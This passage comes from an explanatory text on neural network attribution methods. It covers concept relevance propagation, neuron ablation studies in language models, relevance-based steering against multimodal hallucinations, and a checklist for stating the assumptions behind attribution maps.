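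The exact decomposition covers only the last step, from concepts to logits. An ordinary transformer produces the concepts, so explaining why a sentence activated one of them still requires attribution to tokens. The same difficulty arises there when two words matter only in combination. A concept's name may also describe its role poorly, since the labels came from a program. The remedy does not help someone who has to explain an existing model.

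### Relevance for concepts

A user can also keep the model unchanged and make a narrower claim about it. LRP computes a relevance for every hidden neuron on its way to the input, but the final map omits these numbers. Concept relevance propagation keeps the relevance of one neuron or group of neurons, sets the relevance of the others in that layer to zero, and continues the backward pass from there. In the two-input network with LRP-0, this gives a map of (2, 4) for h1 and (−3, 2) for h2. Their sum is the usual map, (−1, 6), but the separate maps show that x1 contributed positively to the score through h1 and negatively through h2.

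Researchers look at the inputs that activate a neuron most to find out what it represents. *AttnLRP* gives an example from Phi-1.5, a small language model that continues "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons responded to texts about cold, and its output weights favoured words such as "freezing". When the researchers switched it off and strongly activated a neuron for sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This confirms the effect of strongly activating the sweets neuron. It is weaker evidence that the cold neuron was responsible for "Arctic", because activating the sweets neuron strongly enough might have changed the answer even with the cold neuron left on.

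Le and Li (2026) ran a more systematic test in *CRANE*. They looked for neurons in LLaMA 2-7B whose AttnLRP relevance was unusually concentrated for one language, set those neurons to zero, and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each of three languages. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 |
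| Chosen for Vietnamese | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 |
| Same number at random | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 |
| Chosen for Chinese | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 |
| Same number at random | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 |

The neurons that relevance selected for Vietnamese clearly mattered for that language, but calling them "Vietnamese neurons" would be misleading. Removing them also erased about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English and two thirds in Chinese. Guessing scores 0.25 because each question has four answer choices. Removing the neurons selected for Chinese hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese, and removing random neurons hurt Chinese more than removing the selected ones did. Le and Li describe the specialisation as selective but not exclusive, which fits their Vietnamese result better than their Chinese one.

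Relevance can also be used to control a model while it runs. Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes base their answers on what is usually true instead of what the picture shows. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, adjust a model's keys and values before each word so that more AttnLRP relevance falls on the picture, while keeping the predictions close to the originals. With the LLaVA-1.5-7B model, accuracy on questions about whether an object was present rose from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best existing method. The share of sentences that mentioned an invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%, though the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there.

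This is a practical success for relevance summed over many tokens, but it doesn't establish that the relevance of any single image patch is correct. Concept-level relevance still depends on the choice of propagation rule, because that rule determines relevance in the hidden layers. A concept can also be a suppressor, just as a pixel can.

### Stating what a map means

The cheapest remedy is to report more about each map. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use one. They organise the assumptions into five choices:

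- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference, with which the method compares the input;
- the path from the reference to the input, for methods that use one;
- the distribution of altered inputs, for methods that sample them;
- the conservation rule, which fixes what quantity the method divides and passes back.

For the two-input network, "x1 has a relevance of −1" would then become the complete statement "Integrated gradients of the raw score, along a straight line from (0, 0), give x1 a relevance of −1." This doesn't conflict with the +1 that the same method gives from a baseline of (0, 2). For the horse pictures, a full report would also state which of the four questions the map is meant to answer and the result of cutting out the tag.

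This kind of reporting directly addresses hidden baselines and disagreements caused by different settings, and it helps readers spot conclusions that the method can't support. Sarpong and Commey argue for the checklist in a survey of 105 earlier works, but they don't test it with users. The checklist covers only methods that divide one prediction among the input features, so patching, sparse features and concept relevance would need separate standards.

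Even a perfectly documented map can be nearly the same for every class, or highlight a feature that only cancels noise. Documentation also doesn't help much if the reader looks only at the map.
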